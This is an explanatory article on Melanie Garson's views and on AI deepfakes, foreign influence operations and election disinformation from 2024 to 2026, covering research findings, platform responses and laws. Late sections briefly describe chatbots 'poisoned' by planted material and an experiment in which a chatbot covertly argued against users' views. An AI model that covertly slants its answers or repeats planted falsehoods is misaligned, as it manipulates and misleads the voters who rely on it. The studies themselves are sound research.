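# Melanie Garson on AI deepfakes, disinformation and democratic elections

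## Who Melanie Garson is and where her views are recorded

Melanie Garson is an associate professor in international security at University College London (UCL). She studies how new technology changes conflict, diplomacy and the balance of power between states. She also worked for about four years on cyber policy and the geopolitics of technology at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the policy organisation that the former British prime minister founded. Her field includes information warfare, which means using information, and attacking the systems that carry it, to gain advantage over an adversary. This is related to a worry many people had before the 2024 elections, that convincing AI-made fakes would mislead voters or destroy their trust in what they saw and heard.

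### Career and posts

Garson came to technology from law and mediation. According to Jio Institute's *Dr. Melanie Garson*, the fullest published account of her career, she read Oriental Studies at Cambridge, then took a master's in law and diplomacy at the Fletcher School in Massachusetts and a doctorate at UCL. She qualified as a solicitor and worked on international disputes at the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, where her cases covered arbitration, public international law and corporate investigations. She is also an accredited mediator. Her earlier jobs were at organisations in Israel and New York, including the Centre for Jewish Arab Economic Development and the United Nations Association of the USA.

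She has taught at UCL since 2010. Her main course is "From Cyberwarfare to Robots: The Future of Conflict in the Digital Age". She told Cooper in an interview, *Protecting the internet from cables to humans*, that technology was once a single line in her lectures on international security. It grew into a slide, then a lecture, and eventually she lobbied to teach a full ten weeks on it. She founded the course in 2016, according to Cybertech's *Dr. Melanie Garson*, a speaker biography for a conference in Tel Aviv. She also teaches negotiation and tech diplomacy, and trains officials at the British finance ministry in problem-solving.

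Her biographies disagree about whether she still works at the Blair Institute, but her dated appearances mostly settle the question. In July 2022 she was policy lead for Europe, Israel and the Middle East in the institute's Internet Policy Unit, according to CTech's *The internet is “at risk of fracturing” amid geopolitical unrest*. By 10 November, when she recorded *Global Tech Companies and the War in Ukraine* (2022) for her department's podcast, UCL Uncovering Politics, she was cyber policy lead and acting director of the unit. She returned to UCL Uncovering Politics in 2023 as acting director of geopolitics, a title she also has in an undated podcast, *Season 4, Episode 10*.

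Foundation for Science and Technology's *Dr Melanie Garson* (2024) lists her as cyber policy and tech geopolitics lead in February 2024. She held the same post that spring, according to ITSPmagazine's *Hurricanes, Hacktivists, & HPCs*, a long podcast interview, and MIT Technology Review's *Melanie Garson*, her speaker page for the 2024 EmTech Digital Europe conference. IT Arena's *Melanie Garson*, a biography for a 2025 conference, describes her four years at the institute as past and credits her with setting up its cyber policy function, so she left between spring 2024 and that event. OpenUK's *Dr Melanie Garson* and Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Melanie Garson* still list the post as current, but their wording matches the 2024 speaker page almost line for line, so they are probably out of date.

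Several newer roles appear only in undated biographies, none of which lists the Blair Institute as a current employer. She is Ada Lovelace Adjunct Fellow in Technology Geopolitics at the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank. Council on Geostrategy's *Melanie Garson* lists her areas as cybersecurity, emerging and disruptive technologies, and defence resilience. According to the Jio Institute biography, she directs research at ISTARI, a cyber security group. The Outside Context's *The Sixth Domain*, a podcast episode, introduces her as the founder of GeopolitIQ. She also contributed to the "review and challenge" work on the recent British defence review, according to Cybertech. UCL remains her main post, and she appeared under its name in March 2026 in a programme entry, Tech Show London's *Melanie Garson*.

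### Her approach to technology and world order

Garson told ITSPmagazine that much of her work at both UCL and the Blair Institute concerns "the structure of stability of the world order". She asks how new technologies reshape it, who owns and holds those technologies, and how they are distributed among countries. She also asked whether the internet, if it is becoming a public good on which everything else depends, will always be there when people need it.

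She starts from the idea that the internet is a stack of layers. Subsea cables are near the bottom. Above them are data centres, cloud services and the networks that deliver web pages quickly, then the big platforms, and then the information people read. She told UCL Uncovering Politics that most people think of Facebook and Google when they think of technology companies, because they think of the information. She is interested in every layer, including satellites. She also includes the users, and described the internet to Cooper as an ecosystem with a human side as well as a technical one.

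Whoever supplies a layer gains leverage over those who cannot do without it. Garson spoke to ITSPmagazine just after returning from a cyber conference in Africa, where Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and Kaspersky, the Russian security firm, were two of the big presenters. She said both had been reliable partners to African states, while Western governments were "enthusiastic, but fickle" and did not plan for the long term. Some places in Southeast Asia, she said, could live without Google's search engine but not without their basic infrastructure. In her account, this dependence matters politically when states negotiate internet standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and countries vote with their infrastructure provider, perhaps without much thought about the effect on an open internet. She described this as a general tendency and cited no particular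 vote, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

Her evidence on companies is more concrete. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft and Amazon helped move Ukrainian government data out of the country, which kept public services running and the data out of Russia's reach. Google switched off some of its mapping data so that Russian forces could not use it to find people. SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukrainians connected after Russia attacked the satellite network Viasat. Garson argues that these uncoordinated decisions together shifted the balance of power in Ukraine's favour.

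That worries her even though she approved of the outcome. She told ITSPmagazine that a stable order depends on having a rough idea of how each actor will react, and private companies answer to shareholders. Many of their chief executives said moral feeling had guided their choices in Ukraine. Garson did not object to the feeling, but she told UCL Uncovering Politics that companies destabilise the whole system when they pick and choose their interventions by it. She told CTech that the companies felt they were on the right side of history this time, and asked what happens when the case is less clear-cut. Still, she called herself an optimist to Cooper, and told CTech that she tends to believe most technology companies are idealists.

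Generative AI has a modest place in this scheme. By spring 2024 it dominated discussion of technology, and Garson complained that people kept adding advanced tools to the top of a pyramid while taking the old cables and power grids underneath for granted. She called this the "what lies beneath" problem and said she was a bit obsessed with it. Fake videos and cloned voices belong near the top of the pyramid, with the information that people see and hear. Her account of Russia connects the two levels. She said Russia treats information warfare and what Western analysts would call cyber attacks as parts of a single strategy. On that view, a false story about a candidate and an attack on a government network may be parts of the same campaign.

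### The terms, and the elections of 2024

Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A user can type a description of a street riot that never took place, for instance, and get a picture of it. Atlantic Council (2024) lists fakes from the American campaign, including images of a lawless United States under an imagined second term for Joe Biden.

A deepfake is audio, image or video that has been made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. The Institute for Government's *How big a threat is AI and disinformation to elections in 2024?* gives the example of fake audio clips of Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition, that circulated on social media. Text is not a deepfake, however deceptive, even if it is an AI-written article full of invented quotations. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake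 Disinformation* also makes this distinction.

Disinformation is false or misleading content, made with or without AI, that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation. The same claim can be both. For example, a campaigner who invents a wrong polling date to keep rival voters at home spreads disinformation, while a voter who believes it and warns her neighbours spreads misinformation.

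A foreign influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort by a state, or people acting for it, to shape opinion or politics in another country. Just before the American election of November 2024, a fake video appeared with the claim that Arizona was changing its voter rolls in favour of Kamala Harris. HeySoCal's *Experts express caution over post-election AI deepfakes* (2024) reported that three US intelligence agencies attributed the video to Russian internet trolls.

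The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is plausible because convincing fakes exist. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* summarises a talk in which Sam Gregory described politicians dismissing genuine recordings this way. Doubt can do damage even when nobody gains from a lie. After President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke, his office released a video of him to quiet rumours about his health. Many people suspected the video was fake, and Diálogo Político (2025) links their suspicion to the unrest and attempted coup that followed.

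One proposed remedy is the provenance label, a mark or record attached to content to show where it came from and whether AI made or changed it. A simple example is a "made with AI" notice under a campaign picture.

These ideas drew wide attention in 2024 because so many countries voted in the same year. Totals vary with what people count. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* gives about 4 billion eligible voters in more than 60 countries, and Diálogo Político counts 64 countries. The Institute for Government expected more than two billion people in over 50 countries to vote. CIVICUS cites a figure of 50 countries for competitive national elections, which excludes votes whose result was never in doubt.

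The elections took place as tools were spreading that let almost anyone make fake pictures, video and sound, which had once taken skill and money. Some predictions were extreme. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, quotes one warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and another that anyone who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention.

### Her comments on record

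No known article, speech or interview by Garson is devoted to deepfakes or the 2024 elections. Her closest comments on AI and elections are short remarks in conversations about other subjects.

| Date | Outlet or event | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2022 | CTech | Interview | The internet's risk of splintering; a remark on foreign bots and voting |
| 2022 | Cooper | Magazine interview | Threats to the open internet; a mention of deepfakes and of teaching children to spot disinformation |
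| 10 November 2022 | UCL Uncovering Politics | Podcast | Technology companies in the Ukraine war, with information warfare and content moderation |
| 2023 | UCL Uncovering Politics | Podcast | Military technology and AI in the Ukraine war |
| Undated, probably 2023 | *Season 4, Episode 10* | Podcast | Social uses of technology, from search and rescue to predicting climate disasters |
| 16 February 2024 | Foundation for Science and Technology | Podcast | Cyber politics, digital conflict, AI and infrastructure |
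| Spring 2024 | ITSPmagazine | Podcast | Cables, power and computing; a passing remark on cyber attacks before Taiwan's elections |
| 2024 | EmTech Digital Europe (MIT Technology Review) | Conference appearance | No subject on her speaker page |
| Undated | The Outside Context | Podcast | Technology and geopolitics, with a chapter on information warfare |
| 5 March 2026 | Tech Show London | Conference session | Coping with geopolitical uncertainty |

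She may have said more on television. According to her Jio Institute biography, she regularly comments on geopolitics and technology on Bloomberg, the BBC, Sky, CNBC, CNN, Fox News, France 24 and Deutsche Welle, but the biography gives no date or topic for any appearance. In interviews, she has discussed three Blair Institute reports that she co-wrote, all on neighbouring subjects. *The Open Internet on the Brink* is about the internet's infrastructure and governance. *Disruptors and Defenders*, which she wrote with Pete Furlong, is about technology companies in Ukraine, and the third report covers military technology in the war there.

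The closest she comes to the subject is in two remarks from 2022. Speaking to CTech, she mentioned Russian and Chinese bots that tell people how to vote, while urging governments to think more broadly about threats to their political systems. In an interview with Cooper, published in the magazine *ITNOW* as *From Cables to Humans* (2022), she named deepfakes as one feature of a dystopian internet on which nobody can trust what they see. She made both remarks two years before the elections that caused the alarm, and neither is a forecast about them.

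## How AI fakes and foreign operations could affect elections, and what happened

### Garson's warnings

Garson's two remarks from 2022 concern different dangers. She told Cooper that an internet of "double bluff and deep fakes" is a world with "a real mistrust between humans and in humanity". Her remark implies that once people learn that fakes are circulating, they doubt what they see and doubt one another. She also described the reverse, an internet on which people believe whatever they read because a censor has removed everything else. That second danger requires a government that controls the supply of information, so it has little bearing on the democracies that voted in 2024.

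Garson spoke to CTech mainly about hacking. Hackers had crippled essential services in Costa Rica for months and were demanding $20 million, and Garson said cyber attacks were becoming "politically extraordinarily dangerous" as well as criminal. She thought governments were guarding their critical infrastructure, but that the threat to their political systems went beyond foreign bots, and she called it "quite insidious". She did not explain how this threat works, but the Costa Rican case suggests that attackers can do political damage without fakes, by stopping a state from providing services so that citizens lose faith in it.

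In 2024, Garson also discussed attacks on systems with ITSPmagazine, but she said that Russia plans these together with information warfare. *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar point about Russia and China. But it also cites a June 2025 report by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which state actors misused AI mostly for information operations and much less for traditional cyber attacks.

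Since none of these remarks is a forecast, later evidence can test only the mechanisms she described.

### From a fake to a vote

An influence operation has to make content, place it where it looks credible, and spread it. The content then has to reach receptive voters and change what they believe or whether and how they vote. Generative AI has cut the cost of making content more than the cost of the other steps.

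The best-known case of 2024 was domestic. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a phone call in a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. Schneier writes in *AI and the 2024 US Elections* that the voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call and later said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. He paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, and the magician told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes.

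Everything after that was ordinary telemarketing. Kramer needed a list of phone numbers and a company to place the calls, and a false caller ID made them appear to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. For a call to work, the recipient had to pick up, listen, believe the voice and then stay at home. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won easily as a write-in candidate, so the calls did not decide the primary, though they may have kept some voters at home. A good impressionist could have recorded the same message, but with AI Kramer did not need to find one.

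AI has since made it easier to place false stories too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the operatives used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories, and legitimate outlets published some of them. Readers of those published stories would have had little reason to be suspicious, because the outlets were real.

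AI can create accounts and advertisements in bulk to spread disinformation. According to Schneier, the US Department of Justice acted in the summer of 2024 against a Russian bot farm that used AI to impersonate Americans. The Atlantic Council reports that Doppelganger, a Russian operation the department disrupted that September, promoted some of its websites with AI-made social media advertisements. RUSI describes a Chinese operation that generated hundreds of coordinated comments.

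The volume of disinformation is a poor guide to its influence, though. Making content easier to produce helps least with getting people's attention and persuading them. Times Higher Education reports that automated accounts on X spread divisive disinformation around the British election of July 2024, in posts with 150 million views. But one person can account for many views, some viewers may be bots or live abroad, and a view may last less than a second.

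Timing can help an operation at those later steps. Shortly before Slovakia's September 2023 parliamentary election, an audio clip circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denounced it as fake, and independent checks later supported them. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that Slovakia imposes a news moratorium for the 48 hours before an election. Ordinary reporting therefore had to stop when voters needed a correction, but people could still share the clip.

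Releasing a fake late in a campaign leaves less time to rebut it but does not make it more convincing. It also leaves less time for the fake to spread, and by then many voters have made up their minds. Taylor Wessing writes that the damage "had already been done" and notes that Progressive Slovakia lost to its rival Smer. Smer won by about five percentage points, and the firm offers no evidence that the clip changed enough votes to decide the result, or any at all.

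### The Taiwan figure

Garson's only statistic about a 2024 election concerns Taiwan, which voted on 13 January. While discussing hacktivists (politically motivated hackers), she told ITSPmagazine that she thought cyber attacks on Taiwan had risen by something like 3,370% in 2023, "particularly in advance of the elections".

The number comes from Cloudflare's *DDoS Attack Trends for 2023 Q4*. Cloudflare is an American company that carries and protects web traffic, and its data cover only its own network. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website with requests until real visitors cannot get through. Cloudflare found that the share of web requests to Taiwan that belonged to such attacks rose by 3,370% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, to almost 35 times its earlier level.

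The volume of attack traffic rose by 847%, to about nine and a half times its earlier level, a steep rise but far smaller than the headline figure. If the two figures have the same basis, total traffic to Taiwan through Cloudflare's network must have shrunk by nearly three quarters over the year, which would explain much of the gap between them. Attack traffic's share of total traffic also fluctuates widely. By that measure, attacks on Israeli websites fell by 92% over the year, although Israel was at war, while those on environmental services rose by 61,839% around a United Nations climate conference.

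The term "cyber attacks" is too broad, because Cloudflare measured one type of attack in one quarter. The company is partly to blame, because its shorter *DDoS Trends Report* describes the figure simply as an increase in attacks on Taiwanese websites. Cloudflare connects the rise with the coming election and tension with China, but does not attribute it to hacktivists.

The figure also doesn't measure what voters believed. Flooding a website can hide information for a while, but 91% of the attacks that Cloudflare saw that quarter ended within ten minutes. Hui-An Ho of the Taiwan FactCheck Centre describes the disinformation around the Taiwanese election in the Council on Geostrategy's *How can Britain protect itself from electoral interference and disinformation?* (2024). False claims of a rigged vote surged about a month before polling day. Afterwards, videos alleged crimes at polling stations,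 and some passed a million views. Ho writes that they did not lead to widespread doubt about the result, and the new president took office peacefully in May. She gives much of the credit to detailed public records of the count, which let fact-checkers answer quickly. Her account is a practitioner's judgement, not a survey, but it shows how a fake can spread widely without having much effect on what voters believe.

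### What researchers found in 2024

The largest count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a global scientific body. CIVICUS reports that the panel found 215 instances of AI-made electoral disinformation across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. That is just over four per country on average, and CIVICUS calls it much lower than expected. The true number could be higher, because the count leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The count also gives a clip seen by ten people the same weight as one seen by ten million.

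Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of political AI use that the magazine *WIRED* had collected during the year's elections, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They argued that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half without AI at modest cost, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Because journalists collected the cases, the even split is not a reliable estimate for all political AI content. The argument about cost does not depend on the sample, and it fits the New Hampshire robocall well.

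Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, followed the elections as they happened. Before the British vote, they found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023 and judged its effect on specific results to be limited, according to TechInformed. After the American vote, they found no evidence of a measurable effect on the result, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*. But they found viral disinformation in every major election they studied that year, along with AI bot farms that mimicked American voters.

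A finding of "no measurable effect" does not show that AI fakes had no effect. Researchers cannot compare an election with the same election without the fakes, and they could not distinguish a shift of a few thousand votes from the effects of everything else that influences voters. But the finding does count against the more extreme predictions, because a technology that was upending elections should have left some trace in at least one of them.

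The Atlantic Council observed in October 2024 that Americans treated most deepfakes more like memes than like credible evidence. Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024) also mentions AI-made memes about political rivals in India. Times Higher Education found that foreign operations aimed at Britain made little use of deepfake video, partly because it was still hard to produce. They relied instead on automated accounts and networks of fake news sites.

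In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay explain the small effect by arguing that forecasters overestimated AI's influence because they focused on the supply of false content. There was already far more of it online than anyone had time to read, so adding more changes little. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to be looking for it. Even well-funded campaigns struggle to change many minds, since party loyalty and personal circumstances influence people more than a single clip does. This is the most convincing account of 2024 because it explains why fakes could be so cheap to make and still matter so little. However, it is based on how people used the media and tools they had then.

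*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, November 2025) continues the Turing Institute's work on the subject. It covers a year with more than 100 national elections and begins with the rapid evolution of AI tools since 2024. The "poisoned chatbots" in the title are chatbots that learn from or look up false material planted by an operation. This lets the operation reach voters when they ask a chatbot a question, without having to find them first.

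### What the counts miss

Researchers can count public posts far more easily than private messages. An expert quoted by News From The States describes a text message, sent the night before an election, that says the recipient's polling place has moved. The message looks genuine because it gives the old location correctly. He thinks such a message on WhatsApp or by phone could be far more persuasive than a social media advertisement, because people are less used to disinformation addressed to them personally. The robocall worked this way, and it became known because it reached thousands of people, some of whom complained. A few hundred tailored messages might never be discovered. This is a good reason to distrust low counts, though it doesn't show that such messages were common.

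Some of the harm falls on candidates. According to the Munich Security Conference, an estimated 90% of deepfakes are sexual images and videos of women made without their consent, and disinformation actors increasingly use them to push women out of politics. If a woman decides not to stand for office because of such a video, the harm occurs well before polling day, and studies of voters' opinions will not detect it.

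The objection closest to Garson's own worry is about trust. Alexander Babuta, who directs the Turing centre behind these studies, says in a January 2025 article by Stockwell (2025) that fear of interference can damage democracy as much as malicious content does. *Are deepfakes a threat to democracy?* (Black, 2026) cites *The Independent*'s report of a poll by the think tank Demos, in which 30% of 2,005 British adults said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a politician in the run-up to the local and devolved elections of May 2026. The respondents judged for themselves what was AI-made, so some may have counted genuine footage or obvious jokes. The poll is therefore weak evidence about the number of fakes, but better evidence that many voters now suspect AI when they look at political media, which is roughly what Garson described in 2022.

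Experiments give mixed evidence on whether politicians can profit from that suspicion, an effect known as the liar's dividend. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno gave more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but did little when there was video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now offer less protection against such claims.

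### Persuasive chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Newer research challenges one part of Simon and Altay's case, that people's minds are hard to change. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In the study, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Unlike a fake video, a chatbot can answer a person's specific objections.

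Persuasion seems to depend on open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. The result is reassuring about assistants that quietly slant their answers, but less so about foreign operations, which can hide who runs a chatbot and let it argue openly. However, they would still have to get voters to talk to the chatbot, and views on an economic policy are probably easier to shift than the choice of a party.

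These stronger tools were in wide use during the American midterms of 3 November 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) notes that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election". In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) say that the 2026 election is the first national one in which generative AI is cheap, convincing and available to nearly everyone. The recorded incidents date from before the polls closed, so they show how people used AI but not how it affected the result.

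Several deepfakes came from American campaigns. In Georgia's Senate race, Representative Mike Collins' campaign released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff mocking farmers and defending a government shutdown (CBS News, *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*). Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, discusses another from the contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico in Texas. The experts in Walker's article worry that voters will fall for fakes and also begin to doubt what is real.

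Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, such as claims about rigged voting machines. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. A voter who asks about a video that seems to show a machine switching votes could therefore get a wrong answer, even from a chatbot that rejects the conspiracy theory.

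Powers Gardner and Cleland write that election officials now worry less about a fake candidate advertisement than about fake evidence for whatever fraud theory is popular on election night. The registrar of Los Angeles County reported that someone had already used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting during California's June primary to support claims of fraud. Open records of the count had helped fact-checkers refute such claims in Taiwan, but in Los Angeles the same openness provided material for a fake. Officials can still use the original footage to show what was changed, but they have to find the right recording and publish it while people are paying attention.

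## What governments and platforms can do

Garson made her most direct comments on deepfakes in early February 2026, when she told France 24 that they had become far more realistic over the previous year. Asked whether malicious actors were using them, she named fraud and the manipulation of people's images without consent, which mostly affects women and girls. She did not mention elections. She said the danger was growing because the tools are easy to get and fakes are harder to spot, and that individuals and policymakers need to manage it.

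Her detailed proposals are older and come from her work on the Ukraine war with Pete Furlong, then her colleague. Most are in the Tony Blair Institute's *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022). Garson has not applied them to election deepfakes, but the practical problem is similar because in both cases someone has to decide within hours what to do about a false video that is spreading.

### Technology companies as geopolitical actors

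Garson looks to companies partly because they acted faster in Ukraine than governments did. SpaceX answered the Ukrainian government's request for satellite internet in two days. Microsoft found destructive malware just before the invasion and later helped neutralise more than 237 cyber operations against the country.

Companies now take part in decisions that states once made alone. Garson told ITSPmagazine that Microsoft had been present for some key American decisions, and she asked whether anyone knows how such companies will act. She wanted clearer commitments from them, perhaps a code of conduct, and suggested that their boards should consider geopolitics alongside their environmental and social duties. One of her examples was Project Nimbus, the cloud service that Google and Amazon run for the Israeli government. She asked whether the companies could control how a state used data on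 their servers, and whether they should try.

In *Harnessing the Power of Tech Companies for the Hyperconnected Battlefield*, Furlong and Garson (2023) worry mainly that a company may withdraw its help. Elon Musk had threatened to stop paying for Starlink in Ukraine, and the army could not have put a viable alternative in place within a year. They wrote that a country's sovereignty could come to depend on "the whim of an individual CEO".

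Csernatoni (2025), in *Corporate Geopolitics*, also treats technology companies as geopolitical actors, and concludes that governments must insist on transparency and accountability. Garson puts more weight on partnership. When the host of UCL Uncovering Politics asked why the world should support unelected companies instead of controlling them, Garson said it needed to do some of both, because governments should harness the companies' speed for the global good. That is a good reason to work with them, but it doesn't settle who holds them to account. That question matters more in an election than in Ukraine, where most Western companies and governments were on the same side, because a platform's owner may favour a candidate or have a commercial interest in who wins.

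### Removing fakes and limiting their spread

In the early weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Meta and Twitter quickly removed a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. Meta had set up a special operations centre whose staff included Russian and Ukrainian speakers. Several platforms restricted the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and search engines ranked links to Russian disinformation lower. Google, Meta and Twitter also stopped Russian state bodies from earning advertising money on their services. These measures made disinformation harder to place and spread, and less profitable.

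Garson and Furlong judged that the companies' actions together significantly damaged Russia's information operations, but said the exact effect on the war would become clear only with time. The Zelensky video was also an unusually easy case, because the president could deny his own surrender and few of the platforms' Western users wanted the video to stay up. In an election, a platform may have to remove a clip that millions of a candidate's supporters believe or enjoy.

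Removing content caused problems even in Ukraine, where platforms enforcing their rules against violent images risked deleting evidence that war crimes tribunals would need. Meta temporarily allowed calls for violence against Russian soldiers and Vladimir Putin, then narrowed and reversed its decisions after Russia accused it of fuelling hatred. Garson told UCL Uncovering Politics that "policy is being made on the fly".

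Platforms have since become less active. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* says the gradual rollback of moderation and easier AI tools helped a Russian operation thrive. Five of the operation's false claims about France appeared in 38,877 posts on a dozen platforms. Reporters for Indicator's *Digital desecrations* sent TikTok 102 deepfake videos, unrelated to elections, that mocked people who had died tragically. TikTok deleted 41 and labelled some of the others, which shows that a platform can miss many deepfakes until an outsider reports them.

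### Rules written before the crisis

Garson argues that companies should set policy before a crisis instead of improvising. The Tony Blair Institute paper recommends that each company publish a geopolitical policy explaining how it makes decisions in a crisis. A standing crisis board of senior staff and outside experts would then apply that policy as events change. Companies across the industry would also join a self-regulatory "geotechnology board", with members from every layer of the internet, to avoid contradicting one another.

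This would shorten the time between finding a fake and acting on it, which matters most just before polling day, but it would not make fakes easier to detect. A company can also ignore a self-regulatory board's advice or leave the board. Coordination also carries a risk that the paper does not discuss. If a politician persuaded the board that a genuine recording was fake, the recording could disappear from every major platform at once.

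The closest equivalent for elections is the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary agreement that technology companies signed in February 2024. At a seminar that July, recorded in the Franco-British Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Warfare* (2024), Simon Staffell of Microsoft, one of the signatories, said the companies had committed to prevent the misuse of AI, especially for deepfakes and misinformation, with an emphasis on provenance, detection and transparency. These are shared aims, whereas Garson was asking for a specific procedure that would let outsiders predict what a company will do in a given case.

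Provenance labels are the most technical part of the accord. At the same seminar, Laura Ellis of the BBC described its work with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which attaches signed metadata to a picture or recording. Viewers can use this record to check where the item came from and trace it across platforms. Labels therefore work late in an operation, when someone is deciding whether to believe what they see. They help only if the tool that made the item added the record and the platforms kept and displayed it. A propagandist can choose a tool that doesn't add the record, and a voter who hears a cloned voice on the phone has no label to check.

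Evidence on whether the companies kept their promises is indirect. The Munich Security Conference lists company self-regulation among several reasons for AI's negligible impact in 2024, but the impact could have been just as small if the companies had done little, since most voters are hard to persuade. The Brennan Center's tests reflect less well on the companies, since most chatbots still failed to recognise AI-made media two years after the accord. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says that platforms should renew their 2024 commitments to election safety. He said this in April, about six months before the midterms.

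### Should the law target content or technology?

Garson supports regulation as well as partnership. She told UCL Uncovering Politics that content moderation and online safety need rules, and that companies have to fit in with national or global standards. She has not proposed a law on election deepfakes, and people who want one disagree about what it should cover.

*Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights* calls for governments to ban the use of AI to impersonate real people or organisations, and to require watermarks or other provenance tools. Matthew Feeney, who wrote on technology policy for the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, argues instead that the authorities should police content rather than the technology used to make it.

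A ban on AI impersonation would cover the New Hampshire robocall, which used a cloned voice of Joe Biden, but not the same message from a hired impressionist, which would mislead voters just as badly. A law against deceiving people about voting would cover both. A ban on AI impersonation would also prohibit obvious satire unless it made an exception. This is a drawback because many of the political uses that *WIRED* collected were not deceptive.

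Feeney's approach has a drawback too, because a court usually has to establish that a claim was false, and often that the speaker meant to deceive, and by then the election may be over. A labelling rule can take effect before anyone judges the content. Lawmakers can use both approaches for different purposes. They should punish deception regardless of the tool used, and can write AI-specific rules for labelling.

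According to The American Prospect, most American state laws on political deepfakes only require political actors to disclose that they used AI, without limiting or prohibiting its use. A campaign could therefore fake an opponent's words and comply by adding a notice. A foreign operation that hides its identity is unlikely to add one. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, warns in the same article that slow legislation ends up "addressing yesterday's problems". Garson similarly told France 24 that scientific evidence lags a little behind innovation and that policymakers have to act before it catches up.

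The European Union has gone further. At the July 2024 seminar the lawyer Thaima Samman explained that, under its Digital Services Act, a platform that learns of possibly illegal content must make its own legal assessment and decide whether to remove it. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks that their algorithms create. The second duty probably matters more for elections, because many false claims about politicians are legal. The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as technical documentation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

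The main objection to such laws is that they endanger free speech. Samman acknowledged that they give platforms a lot of power, because they let private companies decide what people may say online. A company that fears a fine has good reason to remove anything doubtful, including lawful criticism of a candidate. She replied that the volume and speed of content make this role hard to avoid, and that the courts still make the final decision, since anyone can challenge a platform's ruling.

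That reply works better for ordinary disputes than for elections. A judge who restores a wrongly deleted video a month after the vote upholds a principle, but too late to help the campaign. Samman herself said that courts need training to make decisions at the right pace. Narrow rules would reduce the danger. An official can quickly check a polling date, for instance, whereas a claim that a candidate would ruin the economy is an opinion that voters should hear and judge. Garson recognises the tension over free speech, but her remedy is a transparent process for companies' decisions, which leaves open what they should allow.

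### Helping people judge what they see

Teaching people to recognise disinformation addresses the last step of an operation, when a voter decides what to believe. Garson raised the idea of teaching this to children in her 2022 interview with Cooper. The task may be harder now, since she said in 2026 that fakes had become more difficult to detect. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study from September 2025, in which more than half of Americans were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content.

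Lessons in spotting odd hands or stiff lips will go out of date quickly. It makes more sense to teach people to ask who published a clip and whether anyone reliable has confirmed it. Even this can backfire if it leaves people doubting genuine recordings.

Garson also suggested to France 24 that a flag or "circuit breaker" could interrupt a vulnerable user's conversation with a chatbot about self-harm, giving the user a chance to step back and think critically. A warning before someone shares a disputed video would work similarly, though she did not propose one.

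### An alliance of states and the infrastructure underneath

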